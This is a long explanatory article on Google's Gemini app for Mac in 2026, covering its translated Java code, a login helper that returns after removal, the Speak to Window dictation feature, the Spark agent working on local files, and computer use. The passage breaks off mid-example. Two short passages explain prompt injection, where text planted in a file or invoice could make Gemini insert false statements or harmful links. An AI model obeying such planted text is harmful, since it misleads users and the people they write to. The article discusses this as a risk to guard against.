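Gus Mueller, a Mac developer, looked inside the April release and found 1,856 Objective-C classes whose names start with "Java". A class is a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it. Most Mac developers used Objective-C before Swift. Java is a different language, long used for Android apps, and a newly written Mac app has no obvious need for it. Mueller asked, "What in the world are they doing?" in a post that Tsai quotes in *Gemini App for Mac*.

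Mueller then had Gemini analyse the app and concluded that it seemed to share a lot of code with Android. This is weaker evidence than the class names, because it relies on an AI model's reading of a compiled program. John Gruber makes the claim more firmly in *Google’s Gemini Mac App Is Native, in a Distinctly Google Way* (2026), on his blog Daring Fireball. He writes that the app was produced by a Google tool that converts Java to Objective-C, and that much of its code was originally written for Android.

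Google has such a tool, called J2ObjC, and the class names match what it produces. Google has not confirmed that the Gemini team used it, but no other explanation fits as well.

#### How J2ObjC works

A company that makes the same app for Android and Apple devices would normally have to write everything twice. Google's J2ObjC lets it write part of the app once, in Java, and translate that part into Objective-C. In the J2ObjC documentation, Google recommends the tool for the code behind the interface, such as an app's rules and the way it organises data. J2ObjC does not translate buttons, menus or windows, and Google advises writing those separately for Apple devices, in Objective-C or Swift.

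Suppose Google wants the Send button to work only if the user has typed something or attached a file. A programmer could write that rule in Java:

```java
boolean canSend(int characters, int files) {
  return characters > 0 || files > 0;
}
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". J2ObjC would turn the rule into Objective-C that looks roughly like this:

```objc
- (bool)canSendWithInt:(int)characters withInt:(int)files {
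  return characters > 0 || files > 0;
}
```

The Mac team then builds the button itself in Swift, using Apple's toolkit. Each time the user types or deletes a character, the Swift code runs the translated rule and turns the button on or off. The Android team draws its own button and uses the original Java rule. If Google decides that a voice recording also counts as a message, a programmer changes the Java rule, and both apps get the change in their next versions.

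In a real app, the shared code would do harder jobs, such as keeping a long conversation in the same order on every device. Google calls J2ObjC "beta quality" and warns that new projects usually find bugs in it, but the company has relied on it for apps including Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Drive, according to Google's *Projects that use J2ObjC*.

#### What the 1,856 classes mean

J2ObjC normally names a translated class after the Java package, or group of classes, it came from. Java's standard list class, `ArrayList`, belongs to the package `java.util`, so it becomes `JavaUtilArrayList`. The name of a class from one of Google's own packages would usually start with "ComGoogle".

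Most of the classes Mueller counted are therefore probably parts of Java's standard library, the basic tools that translated code needs to run. They are good evidence that the app contains translated Java, but a poor measure of how much of the app Google took from Android, because even a modest amount of shared code could depend on a large part of the library.

### Is the app native?

The app is native in the usual sense. Google appears to have built the interface with Apple's tools instead of displaying its website in a browser window. At launch, Li noticed Liquid Glass, Apple's translucent design style, in both the mini chat and the side panel of the full window. The code translated into Objective-C is native too, because Objective-C is also one of Apple's languages and runs directly on the Mac's processor.

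Woodward's phrase "100% native Swift" is wrong as a description of the whole app, which has 1,856 Objective-C classes. Woodward may have meant only the code that the team wrote specifically for the Mac, or may have wanted to reassure people who dislike Electron.

Otherwise, Mueller's finding fits Google's account rather well. If the team could reuse code that already worked on phones, it is easier to believe that a few people built so much in under 100 days. Some of the credit would then belong to the engineers who wrote that code, not only to the team's speed or to Antigravity.

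Most users can't tell which language a developer used, so they judge an app by how it looks and behaves. One commenter on Tsai's page suspected that the app was a slightly improved view of the website, partly because its Chat menu lacked the icons that Apple added to menus in macOS Tahoe, the 2025 version. That isn't strong evidence, because Google deliberately made the full window look like the website. In June, Li found parts of Neural Expressive, Google's design style, in the app, with a full redesign still to come. The app will probably keep looking more like Google's other products than like Apple's.

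### The login item that came back

The first complaints about the app's behaviour appeared within days of the release. A MacRumors reader deleted the app after half an hour because it had set itself to open at login. The reader had removed it from the list in System Settings, but the entry returned. The reader went back to a Gemini web app and said the experience had made them prefer ChatGPT again.

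Other users described the same thing. In *Google Gemini behaving badly*, an April thread on the Mac Power Users forum, the original poster had turned the setting off, but the app turned it back on every time it started. Someone replied that many apps add themselves this way and that it is "easily fixable in settings". That is true of most apps, but the original poster had already tried changing the setting.

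A commenter on Holguin's article *Google launches new desktop Gemini app for Mac with screen sharing* had expected Gemini to replace ChatGPT on their MacBook, but decided to stay with ChatGPT after finding that Gemini's login item returned at every launch.

#### The shortcut

One of Tsai's commenters found that pressing Option+Space opened Gemini even when the app was not running, and also restored the login item. This is probably because the helper keeps listening for the shortcut after the user quits the main app.

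This is awkward for anyone who also has ChatGPT, which uses the same shortcut by default. A user who has quit Gemini and removed its login item might press Option+Space out of habit to open ChatGPT. Gemini would open instead and add the login item back. Changing Gemini's shortcut would prevent this, but the login item would still return the next time the user opened Gemini on purpose.

#### Gruber's post and after

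The dispute reached a wider audience on 4 June 2026, when Gruber wrote about it on Daring Fireball after using the app on and off for two months. He named two background programs. GeminiAppLauncher is the helper in the list of login items, and GoogleUpdater is a separate program that can start in the background when needed. According to Gruber, Gemini installs both without asking, silently restores either one if the user removes it, and has no setting to prevent this. He would have kept the app if it had stayed idle in his Applications folder, but he deleted it, along with the files that launched its background programs.

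GoogleUpdater is older than the Gemini Mac app. In *How to permanently uninstall Google Updater from iMac?*, Tatti (2026) described a pop-up that appeared in March and asked to open the updater, after Chrome was already gone from the computer. Turning the updater off in System Settings stopped the pop-ups. Tatti knew of no other Google program on that Mac, so probably nothing was left to turn the updater back on. For a user who keeps the Gemini app, that app could turn it back on.

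On 12 June, eight days after Gruber's post, Google released version 1.72 with a reorganised settings window. Li lists its sections as Appearance, Shortcuts, Personal Intelligence, Gemini's voice, About and Debug. None is for startup, and Li mentions no new startup control. In July Greg Pierce, another developer whom Tsai quotes, complained that the app "doesn't quit when you quit" and forces its icon to the far right of the menu bar.

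In the most recent published test, dated 10 August, Tereshchenko (2026), in *How to uninstall Gemini AI assistant on Mac*, found that version 1.84.4 still installed GeminiAppLauncher. The article also writes that the login item can reappear and that the shortcut stays active until the user removes the app and its helpers. Its publisher, Nektony, sells a program for uninstalling Mac apps and so profits from making the job look difficult, but the article's description agrees with those of people who had nothing to sell.

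Google does not appear to have responded publicly to these complaints or announced a fix. The late November version of its help page for the Mac app does not mention login items, and neither does the FAQ on its product page. Google may have changed the behaviour since August without announcing it.

#### Why Google might want a helper

A keyboard shortcut works only if a program is running to detect it. Google tells users that Option+Space brings up Gemini once the app is "installed and running". For the shortcut to work right after a restart, either the app or a helper has to start at login. A small helper can detect the shortcut without loading the whole app. If neither started at login, the assistant that Google advertises as always a shortcut away would not respond to the shortcut after a restart until the user opened the app.

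An updater is also useful because Google distributes Gemini from its own website and has to deliver new versions itself, whereas Apple's App Store updates the programs people install from it. The version number rose from 1.45 to 1.84 in under four months, and Google warns that some features may not work in an outdated copy. Getting security fixes quickly is especially important for an app that may have permission to capture windows or operate other programs. Users can also update manually by choosing "Check for Updates" from the Gemini menu.

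GeminiAppLauncher was in the app in April, months before Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, came to the Mac, so scheduled tasks can't have been the original reason for including it. They became another reason when Spark arrived in the summer. 9to5Google found a setting that keeps the computer awake to run tasks while the Gemini app is open. A task due at 9 a.m. could fail if the Mac had restarted overnight and nobody had reopened the app.

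None of this justifies putting the helper back after a user has removed it from the list. The user loses the shortcut until they next open the app, but may not mind. Google could offer an "Open at login" switch and not turn it back on after the user turns it off.

The cause may be careless programming. If the app adds its helper every time it starts, without checking whether the user has removed it, that would produce the behavior people described. Gruber's post and months of updates have made this explanation less persuasive than it was in April.

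The users who complained objected that Google's app had reversed a choice they had made about their own computer. None reported catching the helper reading their screen or files. But Google also asks them to trust it to capture only the window they choose, and ignoring a much smaller choice gives them less reason to do so.

#### Removing the app completely

Dragging Gemini to the Trash does not remove everything. Tereshchenko recommends quitting the app, moving it to the Trash, deleting its settings and stored data from the user's Library folder, and then removing GeminiAppLauncher from Login Items & Extensions. GoogleUpdater may also be listed there, but Chrome or another Google program may still need it.

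The Library folder also has a shared "Google" folder, which should stay because Chrome and Google Drive keep data there. A Gemini web app is much easier to remove because it doesn't install the two background programs.

### What reviewers thought

Early reviews were mostly positive. John Voorhees of MacStories, who preferred the app to his own Safari web app, called it a "pleasant surprise" that Google had used Swift, though he had only recently downloaded the app and said he had just begun testing it. He also wrote that it had all the website's tools, but Gems were missing. iDrop News thought the app felt much better suited to the Mac than Gemini in a browser, with its own window, Dock icon and place in the menu bar.

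Two days after the release, Android Authority's *I tried the new Gemini Mac app* (2026) rated the Gemini app on par with ChatGPT's and praised how quickly it opened. The reviewer had hoped it would replace Spotlight for looking up everything on a Mac, but it could not find local files and programs, which Google's search app for Windows can do. It also needed a separate panel to answer even a simple multiplication, whereas Spotlight shows the result in the search box.

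The reviewer also missed having Gemini Live and found that the app supported only one Google account at a time. The single-account limit makes it easier for people who use Gemini at work and at home to share a work document from a personal account by mistake.

Opinions were less favourable among people who had used the app for longer. In *The better way to use Gemini on the Mac*, Hall (2026), who had used Gemini regularly on a Mac since before the app existed, still preferred the web app made with Safari's "Add to Dock" command. Command+N opens another chat window in the web app, so Hall can keep several conversations in view. Chats that appear only in a list are easier to forget. Gruber's post made Hall realise that he had been keeping the Mac app mainly to check whether Google had improved it.

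Hall also complained about the conversation that the app would not continue and about its icon, which macOS displayed inside a grey frame because it did not fit Apple's required shape. A week later, Google replaced the grey background with a white one, which probably fixed the icon problem.

Gruber criticized the app itself less harshly than its background programs. He found it "not bad" but not especially good. He ranked it above Claude's app, which uses Electron, and below ChatGPT's, which he considered the best native Mac app for an AI model, though not a great Mac app.

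The early and later reviews differ partly because the reviewers had used the app for different lengths of time. A reviewer can appreciate a quick shortcut in an afternoon, but won't find a login item annoying until it has come back. People also use Gemini differently. The mini chat suits someone who asks short questions while working in another program, and even the commenter who complained to Tsai about the shortcut liked being able to continue a temporary chat there. Hall's web app is better for long conversations side by side, and it doesn't add a login item.

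## Speaking into other apps, July 2026

For its first three months, the Gemini Mac app showed answers only in its own window, so users had to copy them into emails or documents. On 29 July 2026 Google released Speak to Window, a voice mode that puts text or images directly into the program the user is working in. It was available to everyone with the app. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, had reached the Mac a month earlier, but only for subscribers to the most expensive plan.

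Google had previewed the feature in May at I/O, its annual developer conference. It requires version 1.88 of the app, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini for macOS rolling out voice control and Gboard Rambler-level transcription* (2026). The term "voice control" overstates what the feature does in Google's examples, which all end with new text or a new image. None has Gemini pressing a button in another program. Google calls the whole feature Speak to Window on its help page, but uses the name of its simpler half in *Here's how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026).

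### Hold, speak, release

To answer an email, the user clicks in the reply, holds down the Fn key (marked with a globe on newer keyboards) and talks. A small pill-shaped overlay with a moving waveform appears at the bottom of the screen. When the user releases the key, the app submits the recording, and the finished text appears at the cursor.

To avoid holding a key during long dictation, the user can tap Fn twice to start and once more to finish. Clicking the Speak to Window icon in Gemini's prompt box also starts a session. The user can change the separate shortcuts for holding and tapping in the app's settings.

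Gemini edits the transcript by removing each "um" and "ah", dividing the text into paragraphs or bullet points, and applying corrections that the speaker makes along the way. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, which introduces the speech model behind the feature, gives the example "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday", for which the final text should mention only Wednesday.

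*Google bringt systemweite KI-Spracheingabe auf den Mac* (2026), an article on the German Apple news site ifun.de, describes this clean-up as the difference between Gemini and the dictation built into macOS, which leaves users to tidy the raw text themselves. Gemini's version is more useful for most emails but less suitable for transcribing an interview, where the hesitations may matter. Google describes no setting that turns the clean-up off.

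Google doesn't mention a preview either. Once the user releases the key, the text appears without further approval, although they still have to send it if it's in an email or a chat.

The microphone button in Gemini's own chat only turns speech into a question for Gemini. The user then sends the question, and the answer stays in the chat.

#### What macOS has to allow

Dictation is on by default in Gemini, but the app still needs permissions from macOS. It needs access to the microphone, almost certainly Accessibility to put text into other programs, and probably Screen Recording to read the active window. Digital Trends' *Gemini on Mac can now type what you say* says "there's nothing to set up first", which is true only of Gemini's own settings. Google does not list the permissions for this feature, and the small print on its product page says only "Setup required".

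Accessibility allows far more than Speak to Window needs, but macOS 15 and 26 have no smaller permission to offer.

### Dictation or instruction

By default, Speak to Window only takes dictation. A setting called "Use reasoning" lets the user give instructions as well. With it on, Gemini decides from the words and the context whether the user is dictating a sentence or asking for something, and Friedman and Zhou (2026), in *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*, describe three kinds of request it can then handle:

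- summarising highlighted files, images or documents
- rewriting highlighted text, for example as an executive summary
- making an image, or changing one, such as producing a dark version of an illustration

The speech model detects when a request needs more than transcription and passes the work to other Gemini models, which analyse the files or generate the image. The result appears at the cursor.

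Depending on the request, Gemini uses the user's speech, the active window and anything highlighted. If the user highlights a paragraph and says "make this friendlier", Gemini takes "this" to mean that paragraph, and the rest of the window can help it understand the subject.

It is less clear what Gemini reads when reasoning is off. Friedman and Zhou mention the screen only in connection with reasoning, which suggests that plain dictation uses only the microphone. But Google's help page describes Speak to Window in general as sharing the highlighted window and any highlighted content. Google's privacy terms, as ConductAtlas summarises them, also cover the audio and the active window, with no exception for dictation. Someone dictating beside a confidential document therefore can't be sure that turning reasoning off keeps the document from Google.

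### From the vet's files to the kennel

Google's main example is a dog owner who has several files from the vet and asks Gemini to "summarize my dog's medical history in an email to the kennel". With reasoning on, the owner could do it like this:

| What the owner does | What Gemini reads | What Gemini writes |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the vet's files on the desktop | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Taps Fn twice and makes the request | The speech, the highlighted files and the active window | Nothing |
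| Opens a blank email, clicks in the body and taps Fn again | Possibly the email window too | Nothing |
| Waits with the email in front | Nothing more from the owner | The summary, at the cursor |
| Checks the email and sends it | Nothing | Nothing |

Gemini reads the vet's files but writes only in the email, which makes this safer than asking an agent to reorganise the folder. The owner probably has to fill in the kennel's address, since Google's description covers only the body of the email.

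Checking the summary is the difficult part. The owner can see at a glance that the email is in the right place, but not whether Gemini has left out an allergy or copied the wrong dose of a medicine. The kennel will see only the email, so the owner should compare at least the medicines and doses with the originals. Gemini also has to receive the files to summarise them, including any details the kennel doesn't need, such as an address or a bill.

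Digital Trends describes another of Google's demonstrations, in which a user planning a team dinner highlights files about the budget and people's dietary restrictions, then asks Gemini for a reminder email. In the same request, the user asks for nearby bubble tea shops, which Gemini finds in Google Maps and adds as a postscript.

A file can also contain prompt injection, which is text planted there that an AI system treats as its user's instructions. With Speak to Window, such text could put a false statement or a harmful link into an email that is ready to send. The owner's vet is unlikely to plant such text, but people also summarise files from strangers.

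### Where it can go wrong

Using one key for both dictation and instructions saves the user from choosing between them, but Gemini has to infer which one the user wants. Suppose a manager has a report open, with reasoning on, and dictates a message to a colleague: "Summarise this in three bullet points by Friday." Gemini might type the sentence, as the manager intended, or write the three bullet points. It might also make the opposite mistake and type out a request that the user wanted it to carry out.

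Turning reasoning off prevents the first mistake, because Gemini then only cleans up what the user says and writes it down. The switch is in the app's menu under Gemini > Settings > Speak to Window. Rewriting, summaries and images are unavailable while reasoning is off, so leaving it off suits people who dictate all day and rarely give instructions.

When a user highlights text, Gemini uses it as material for the answer and also replaces it with the answer. This works well for shortening a paragraph, but it is a problem for a user who highlights a page of meeting notes and asks for a list of the decisions, because the list would replace the notes.

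Google's solution is to deselect the text after starting the session. The user highlights the notes, starts Speak to Window so that Gemini picks them up, and then clicks where the list should go. Clicking is easier after a double tap than while holding the Fn key. Users can easily forget to deselect the text, and a better design might ask before replacing a whole page. Many programs can undo the replacement, but the user has to notice it first.

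The answer can also end up in the wrong program, because Gemini puts it in whichever window is active when the response is ready, not the one where the user started. The vet example depends on this, since the owner starts with the files and finishes in the email. But if the owner opens a chat with a friend while waiting, the dog's medical history could appear in the message box.

Dictation leaves little time to switch windows before the text appears. Summarising several files takes longer, and people tend to turn to something else while they wait. It is safest to put the cursor where the text should go and keep that window in front until it appears.

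Pressing Esc or clicking Close stops a session. Google does not say whether this cancels a request the user has already submitted or only one they are still speaking. Anyone who realises too late that they have changed windows may therefore need to return to the right one as well as press Esc.

### Languages and availability

At launch, Google offered Speak to Window in English to all Mac app users worldwide, with no subscription required. By default, dictation was on and reasoning was off. The product page described the same defaults in September.

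Google has been slow to add languages, even though its speech model can recognise more than 85 and follow a speaker who switches between them. When Google introduced the model to developers on 26 August, the Mac app still offered only English. *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June that the ordinary microphone button already accepted over 70 languages on phones and would do so on the website a week later.

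Digital Trends expected more languages for Speak to Window by the end of 2026. Friedman and Zhou promised them only "soon", and Google's help page from late November doesn't list any. Four months after the release, that page still says the feature "is rolling out over time", so some users may not have it even with the latest version of the app.

Speak to Window is not available on Windows. On its current product page, Google lists dictating and refining text across apps as a feature of the Mac version, and promises to bring more of the Mac features to the Windows app over time.

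### How accurate and how fast

Reviewers do not appear to have published a hands-on test of Speak to Window. The available measurements cover Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, the speech model, which developers can use in their own programs.

Testers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Google cites rates of 4.0% for live speech and 2.6% for recordings, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Superwhisper's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, a benchmark page from the maker of a competing dictation app, gives an average of 8.2% over eight collections of recordings. In a 200-word email, a 4.0% rate means about eight mistakes and an 8.2% rate means about 16.

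Superwhisper has a reason to favor its own product, but the two tests also used different recordings. Superwhisper measured an error rate of 4.6% for Australian English, close to Google's figure, and 10.7% for recordings of meetings. One person dictating at a quiet desk is easier to transcribe than several people in a meeting, so Mac users can probably expect an error rate closer to the lower figures.

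Neither test establishes how well the clean-up works. A strict count would treat correctly dropping "Tuesday" after the speaker changes it to Wednesday as an error, because the speaker did say the word. A low error rate also can't show how often Gemini removes a phrase that the speaker meant to keep. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, still labels smart dictation and formatting "Experimental", although Mac users get them by default.

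Superwhisper measured an average wait of 2.34 seconds for the text. Google advertises less than a second for the live version of the model. The longer wait is tolerable after a paragraph but would be annoying after every short reply in a chat. Neither figure covers requests that involve files or images, which require further work by other models.

### Against other dictation apps

Digital Trends notes that Wispr Flow and Willow already removed filler words from dictation on the Mac and placed the finished text at the cursor, but each is a separate download, and some such apps charge a subscription. The article suggests that people who already have Gemini may no longer need a separate dictation app. That is a fair point about price and convenience, but the article does not compare how well the apps transcribe.

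Android Authority's *I wanted Google's secret AI dictation app to replace Wispr Flow* describes an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to replace Wispr Flow on a Mac with AI Edge Eloquent, a separate, free dictation app from Google. The reviewer, who relied on Wispr Flow, found Eloquent "frustratingly unreliable at times". Eloquent works offline, whereas Speak to Window sends the user's speech to Google, so the review is weak evidence of the newer feature's accuracy.

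One reader who commented on the ifun.de article preferred to wait for Apple to build the same feature into macOS, and hoped the Mac would then process speech offline.

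## Working on local files with Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can sort a folder or turn invoices into a spreadsheet. Unlike Speak to Window, it works in the background and can change files the user doesn't have open. Google announced it on 19 May 2026, added it to the Mac app on 30 June and now calls it Tasks.

At I/O, Google described Spark as a "24/7 personal AI agent". According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), trusted testers got access that day, and a beta for Google AI Ultra subscribers in the US was due within weeks. Android Authority's *Google is giving Gemini far more control over your Mac than before* (2026) reported that Spark would come to the Mac app "later this summer" and work with local files there.

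Users direct Spark with tasks, schedules and skills. A task is the goal, a schedule sets when Gemini works on it, and a skill is a saved set of instructions for how to do it. The Mac version has had all three since June. Skills also make up for the April app's lack of Gems. Google plans to start removing Gems from personal accounts in November and to convert them into skills automatically, according to *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

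### Turning invoices into a budget

The post that announced the Mac version, Google's *Gemini Spark updates*, gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that Spark makes from the latest invoices on the user's computer and then updates on a schedule. A freelancer who keeps invoices in one folder could set this up in four steps:

1. Link the folder in the sidebar of the Gemini app.
2. Start a task and ask for "a budget spreadsheet from these invoices, updated every Friday at 5 p.m."
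3. Follow the work in a side panel, which lists the steps, the schedule and the files Gemini has read or changed.
4. Open the new spreadsheet in Google Sheets and check the figures.

#### Which files Spark can reach

Users give Spark access to a folder by linking it, according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026). Chrome Story's *Gemini Spark for Mac* (2026) adds that Spark can read, organise or change files only in linked folders, and that users can remove this access from the sidebar at any time. macOS may also prompt for consent, and Google has tied shared folders to the Accessibility permission.

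Gemini only needs to read the invoices for the budget, but the link also lets it change them, and macOS has no read-only option that would prevent this. The freelancer could instead link a folder that contains only copies. Uploading the invoices to the task also protects the originals, but the freelancer would then have to upload each new invoice by hand, which defeats the purpose of scheduling the task.

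#### What leaves the Mac

Google has not explained exactly which parts of a task run on the Mac, but the contents of the invoices have to go to its servers. Gemini can also run code on what Google calls a remote computer, where it saves data for later sessions. The user can delete this data in Spark's settings on the Gemini website.

*Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), a Taiwanese report by 商傳媒 that draws on The Verge, describes these computers as isolated virtual machines, each reserved for one account. This keeps the freelancer's invoices separate from other users' data, but Google still has the invoices.

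| Part of the job | Where it happens | Does Gemini ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoices | The Mac and Google's servers | The user links the folder once |
| Working out the budget | Google's servers | No |
| Creating the spreadsheet | Google Drive | Probably not |
| Updating it each Friday | The Mac, Google's servers and Google Drive | Yes if other people share the spreadsheet; unclear if it is private |
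| Emailing it to an accountant | Gmail | Yes |

#### When Gemini asks for approval

In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google promises confirmation only for "certain actions", such as sending messages, modifying the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms. Google's less detailed desktop page overstates how often Gemini asks by inviting users to "approve every action with one tap".

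Although "modifying your data" could cover almost anything Spark does to a file, the same help page specifically requires approval for edits to shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations. This suggests that Gemini can edit private ones without approval. If the freelancer shares the budget with an accountant, Friday's update may have to wait until the freelancer approves it.

#### When the schedule runs

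The Mac has to be on for Gemini to read new invoices stored there. Gemini also skips a scheduled run if the user already has 15 tasks in progress.

The weekly update may not have worked as advertised at first. Google promised it on 30 June, but its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists editing private spreadsheets as a new ability on 14 July. Until then, Spark may have had to create a new spreadsheet each week, unless it could already edit the ones it had made.

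Google advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive information, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. Many people would consider their invoices sensitive, so Google's own example fits this advice poorly. Errors are also easy to miss in a budget that updates itself. If Gemini misread a $1,250 invoice as $1,520, the total would be $270 too high, and the freelancer might not notice for months.

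An invoice from a stranger could also contain prompt injection, so it is safer to link a folder of invoices from known suppliers than the whole Downloads folder.

### Sorting and moving files

In Google's other example, the user asks Spark to sort all the PDFs in Downloads into specific folders. AppleInsider reports that Spark moves the files directly on the Mac, as the user would. This requires linking the Downloads folder, which on many Macs holds years of bank statements, contracts and installers.

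A request such as "sort these PDFs" leaves Gemini to choose the categories. It might put a receipt for a laptop under "Receipts", "Work" or "Computers", and the user may later look in the wrong folder. The user can make this less likely by naming the folders in the request and asking Gemini to list where each file would go before it moves any. The user can save those instructions in a skill for next time.

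#### Mistakes and tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of how reliably Spark handles files on a Mac or documented a case of it losing one. AppleInsider gave a general warning that an AI agent could delete an important file because it "thought it needed to", but did not report Spark doing so. Google calls Spark experimental and tells users that their supervision is the most important protection.

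The most detailed accounts of Spark in use come from Google. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) relays several from Josh Woodward, the executive in charge of the product, who used it to book a car service, investigate a high electricity bill and buy a charger. None of these accounts involves sorting files on a Mac.

#### What the user can undo

Google doesn't describe an undo command for files on the Mac. The panel beside a task lists the files Gemini read or updated, which helps the user find a misplaced PDF and move it back. The user may need a backup to recover a document that Gemini has overwritten, so it makes sense to have one before linking a folder.

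When Gemini changes a document in Google Workspace, its confirmation message links to the document, where the user reverses the change by hand. Google Sheets also keeps earlier versions of a spreadsheet, but a sent email is much harder to take back.

Turning Spark off deletes the data on Google's remote computer and in its remote browser, but does not delete or revert any file that Gemini created or changed. It also pauses schedules, which resume automatically if the user turns Spark on again, even months later.

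### Which features have reached the Mac

Google announced several of Spark's features before they worked in the Mac app, and some still don't.

| Feature | Status on the Mac |
|---|---|
| Sorting files and building documents from them | Available since 30 June |
| Starting a task on the Mac from another device | Available since 14 July |
| Connected apps from other companies | Available since 13 October at the latest |
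| Custom apps through the Model Context Protocol | Probably available |
| Checkout with Google Pay | Announced only for the web, Android and iOS |
| Reading and sending iMessages | No sign of a release |

#### Tasks from a phone

A user away from their desk can ask Gemini on a phone to find a sales report on their Mac, take the total revenue from it and email the figure. Spark has to be set up on that Mac. Gemini can notify the user on the phone when a task needs their input. Before the release, Android Authority's *Google could soon let you control desktop Gemini from your phone* reported code for a menu for people with several computers to choose one.

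This makes a linked folder more exposed, because someone who picks up the user's unlocked phone could ask Gemini for documents that exist only on a Mac at home. Unlinking a folder after a one-off job removes that risk.

#### Connected apps

Connected apps let Gemini use other services through the user's accounts. Google first offered Canva, Dropbox, Instacart, OpenTable and Zillow Rentals on the web and phones, and promised them for the Mac within weeks. The October release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describe a "Customise" menu in the desktop app for connecting more than 40 apps and services. Google now advertises more than 50 from other companies, including the accounting program QuickBooks. Most work only in English in the US, and all are off until the user connects them.

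Users can connect a service that Google does not list by adding a custom app through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an assistant to other services. The service's operator runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions, such as looking up an order, and carries them out when the assistant requests them. The user gives Gemini the server's web address. Google announced custom apps together with the Mac version and did not mention a delay for them on the Mac, although it did for Canva and the others.

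#### iMessage

On 18 September 2026, Li reported that an update to the Mac app prepared it to read and send messages in Apple's Messages app. The Czech article *Google vylepšuje integraci aplikace Gemini pro Macy s iMessage* (Sobotka, 2026) added that Gemini would also be able to search them. Its headline presents these features as already available, but its summary describes them as still in preparation, as does the Polish article *Gemini na Macu zyska integrację z Wiadomościami* (iMagazine, 2026).

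Google does not appear to have released the integration. Neither its release notes up to 17 November nor its current desktop page mentions it. If Google releases it, the integration may need Full Disk Access to read stored messages.

The integration Li found is easily confused with a feature Google released on 17 November, which lets users in the US text Gemini from iMessage or Google Messages to assign a task. With that feature, Gemini receives what the user sends it in that conversation, whereas the integration would let it read the user's conversations with other people.

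### From Spark to Tasks

Tasks is the new name for Spark on the Mac. On its earlier Mac page, Google told users to "use Gemini Spark to clean up your folders". Its current desktop page has almost the same sentence, with "Tasks in Gemini" in place of "Gemini Spark". The change began on 12 October, when Google put a "Task" button above the prompt box in the main chat and called it the "new home for Spark" (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*).

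The new name is confusing because Google already has a to-do list app called Google Tasks. Gemini can edit items there, and can change many private ones at once without asking for confirmation. Google's help page still used the name Spark in late October, so users may see both names.

### Who can use it

When Spark came to the Mac, it required Google AI Ultra, then at least $100 a month. Google has since opened it to many more people:

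| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Ultra subscribers, in the Mac app and in English |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers in more countries and all of Gemini's languages |
| 16 July | Google AI Pro subscribers in the US, in English |
| 17 November | All adults in the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, free |

Google's announcements were inconsistent about where the Mac version was first available. Its blog post and *Gemini Spark comes to Google's Gemini app for macOS* (Moon, 2026) described the beta as initially limited to the US, while Google's release notes referred to "supported countries".

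The July expansion left out the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. That exclusion probably still holds, because Google's help page listed it in late October and none of these places was among the six countries in November. Outside those six, Google now offers Tasks only to Pro and Ultra subscribers in "select countries".

Free access probably extends to the Mac app, since Google's announcement doesn't limit it by device. Whether it covers work on local files is less certain, because Google's desktop page still reserves unnamed "selected features" for subscribers. A user without a subscription can check by looking for the option to link a folder.

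## Operating other apps, November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Google added computer use to the Gemini Mac app, so Gemini can operate software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Gemini could already change files in linked folders. It can now also work in programs and websites that Google has no connection with, such as a design tool or a courier's site.

*Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents the feature as help with repetitive tasks. Google's examples include colour-grading a batch of photos and preparing pictures of clothes for resale websites (Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf*, 2026). *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app* (Moon, 2026) adds eBay listings to these examples.

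To have Gemini operate another app, the user includes "@Computer use" in a prompt. According to Deutscher's *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (2026), Gemini then finds the right app, makes a plan and works through it. A task can take dozens of actions. The user can also build on the result, for example by having Gemini make an image in a design tool and then turn it into a small app in the code editor Visual Studio Code.

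A screenshot in GadgetBond's *Gemini for Mac can now automate desktop tasks in the background* (2026) shows a request to turn a butterfly sketch into a 3D model that an animator can move. Below the request, it shows steps labelled "Thinking it through" and a preview of Blender, the 3D program Gemini is using.

### How Gemini operates an app

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents, describes a loop:

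1. The app sends the model the user's request and an image of the screen.
2. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing a word.
3. The app carries out the action.
4. The app captures a new image and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action.

The loop continues until the task is finished or the model needs something from the user. Google has not confirmed that the Mac app works exactly this way, but the steps and preview in the screenshot fit the description.

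The model only names an action, and the app operates the mouse and keyboard, so the app can block the action or ask the user first. According to Google's guide, each action also comes with an "intent", the model's explanation for that step. The intent can help a user follow the work, but it can be wrong, as can the action.

Small errors add up over a long task. If Gemini got each action right 99% of the time, it would complete 40 actions without a mistake only about 67% of the time. The new image after each step lets it correct some mistakes. If a click misses a menu, for example, the next image shows that the menu is still closed.

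Computer use almost certainly needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, as 9to5Google expected in *Gemini readies agent to drive your Mac and ‘organize your files’*.

### Getting a shipping quote

In another of Google's examples, Gemini takes weights and addresses from PDFs on the Mac and enters them in a form for a shipping quote. Suppose a shop owner has three parcels to send and a PDF for each order. The owner asks Gemini to get a price for all three from a courier's website, but not to book anything.

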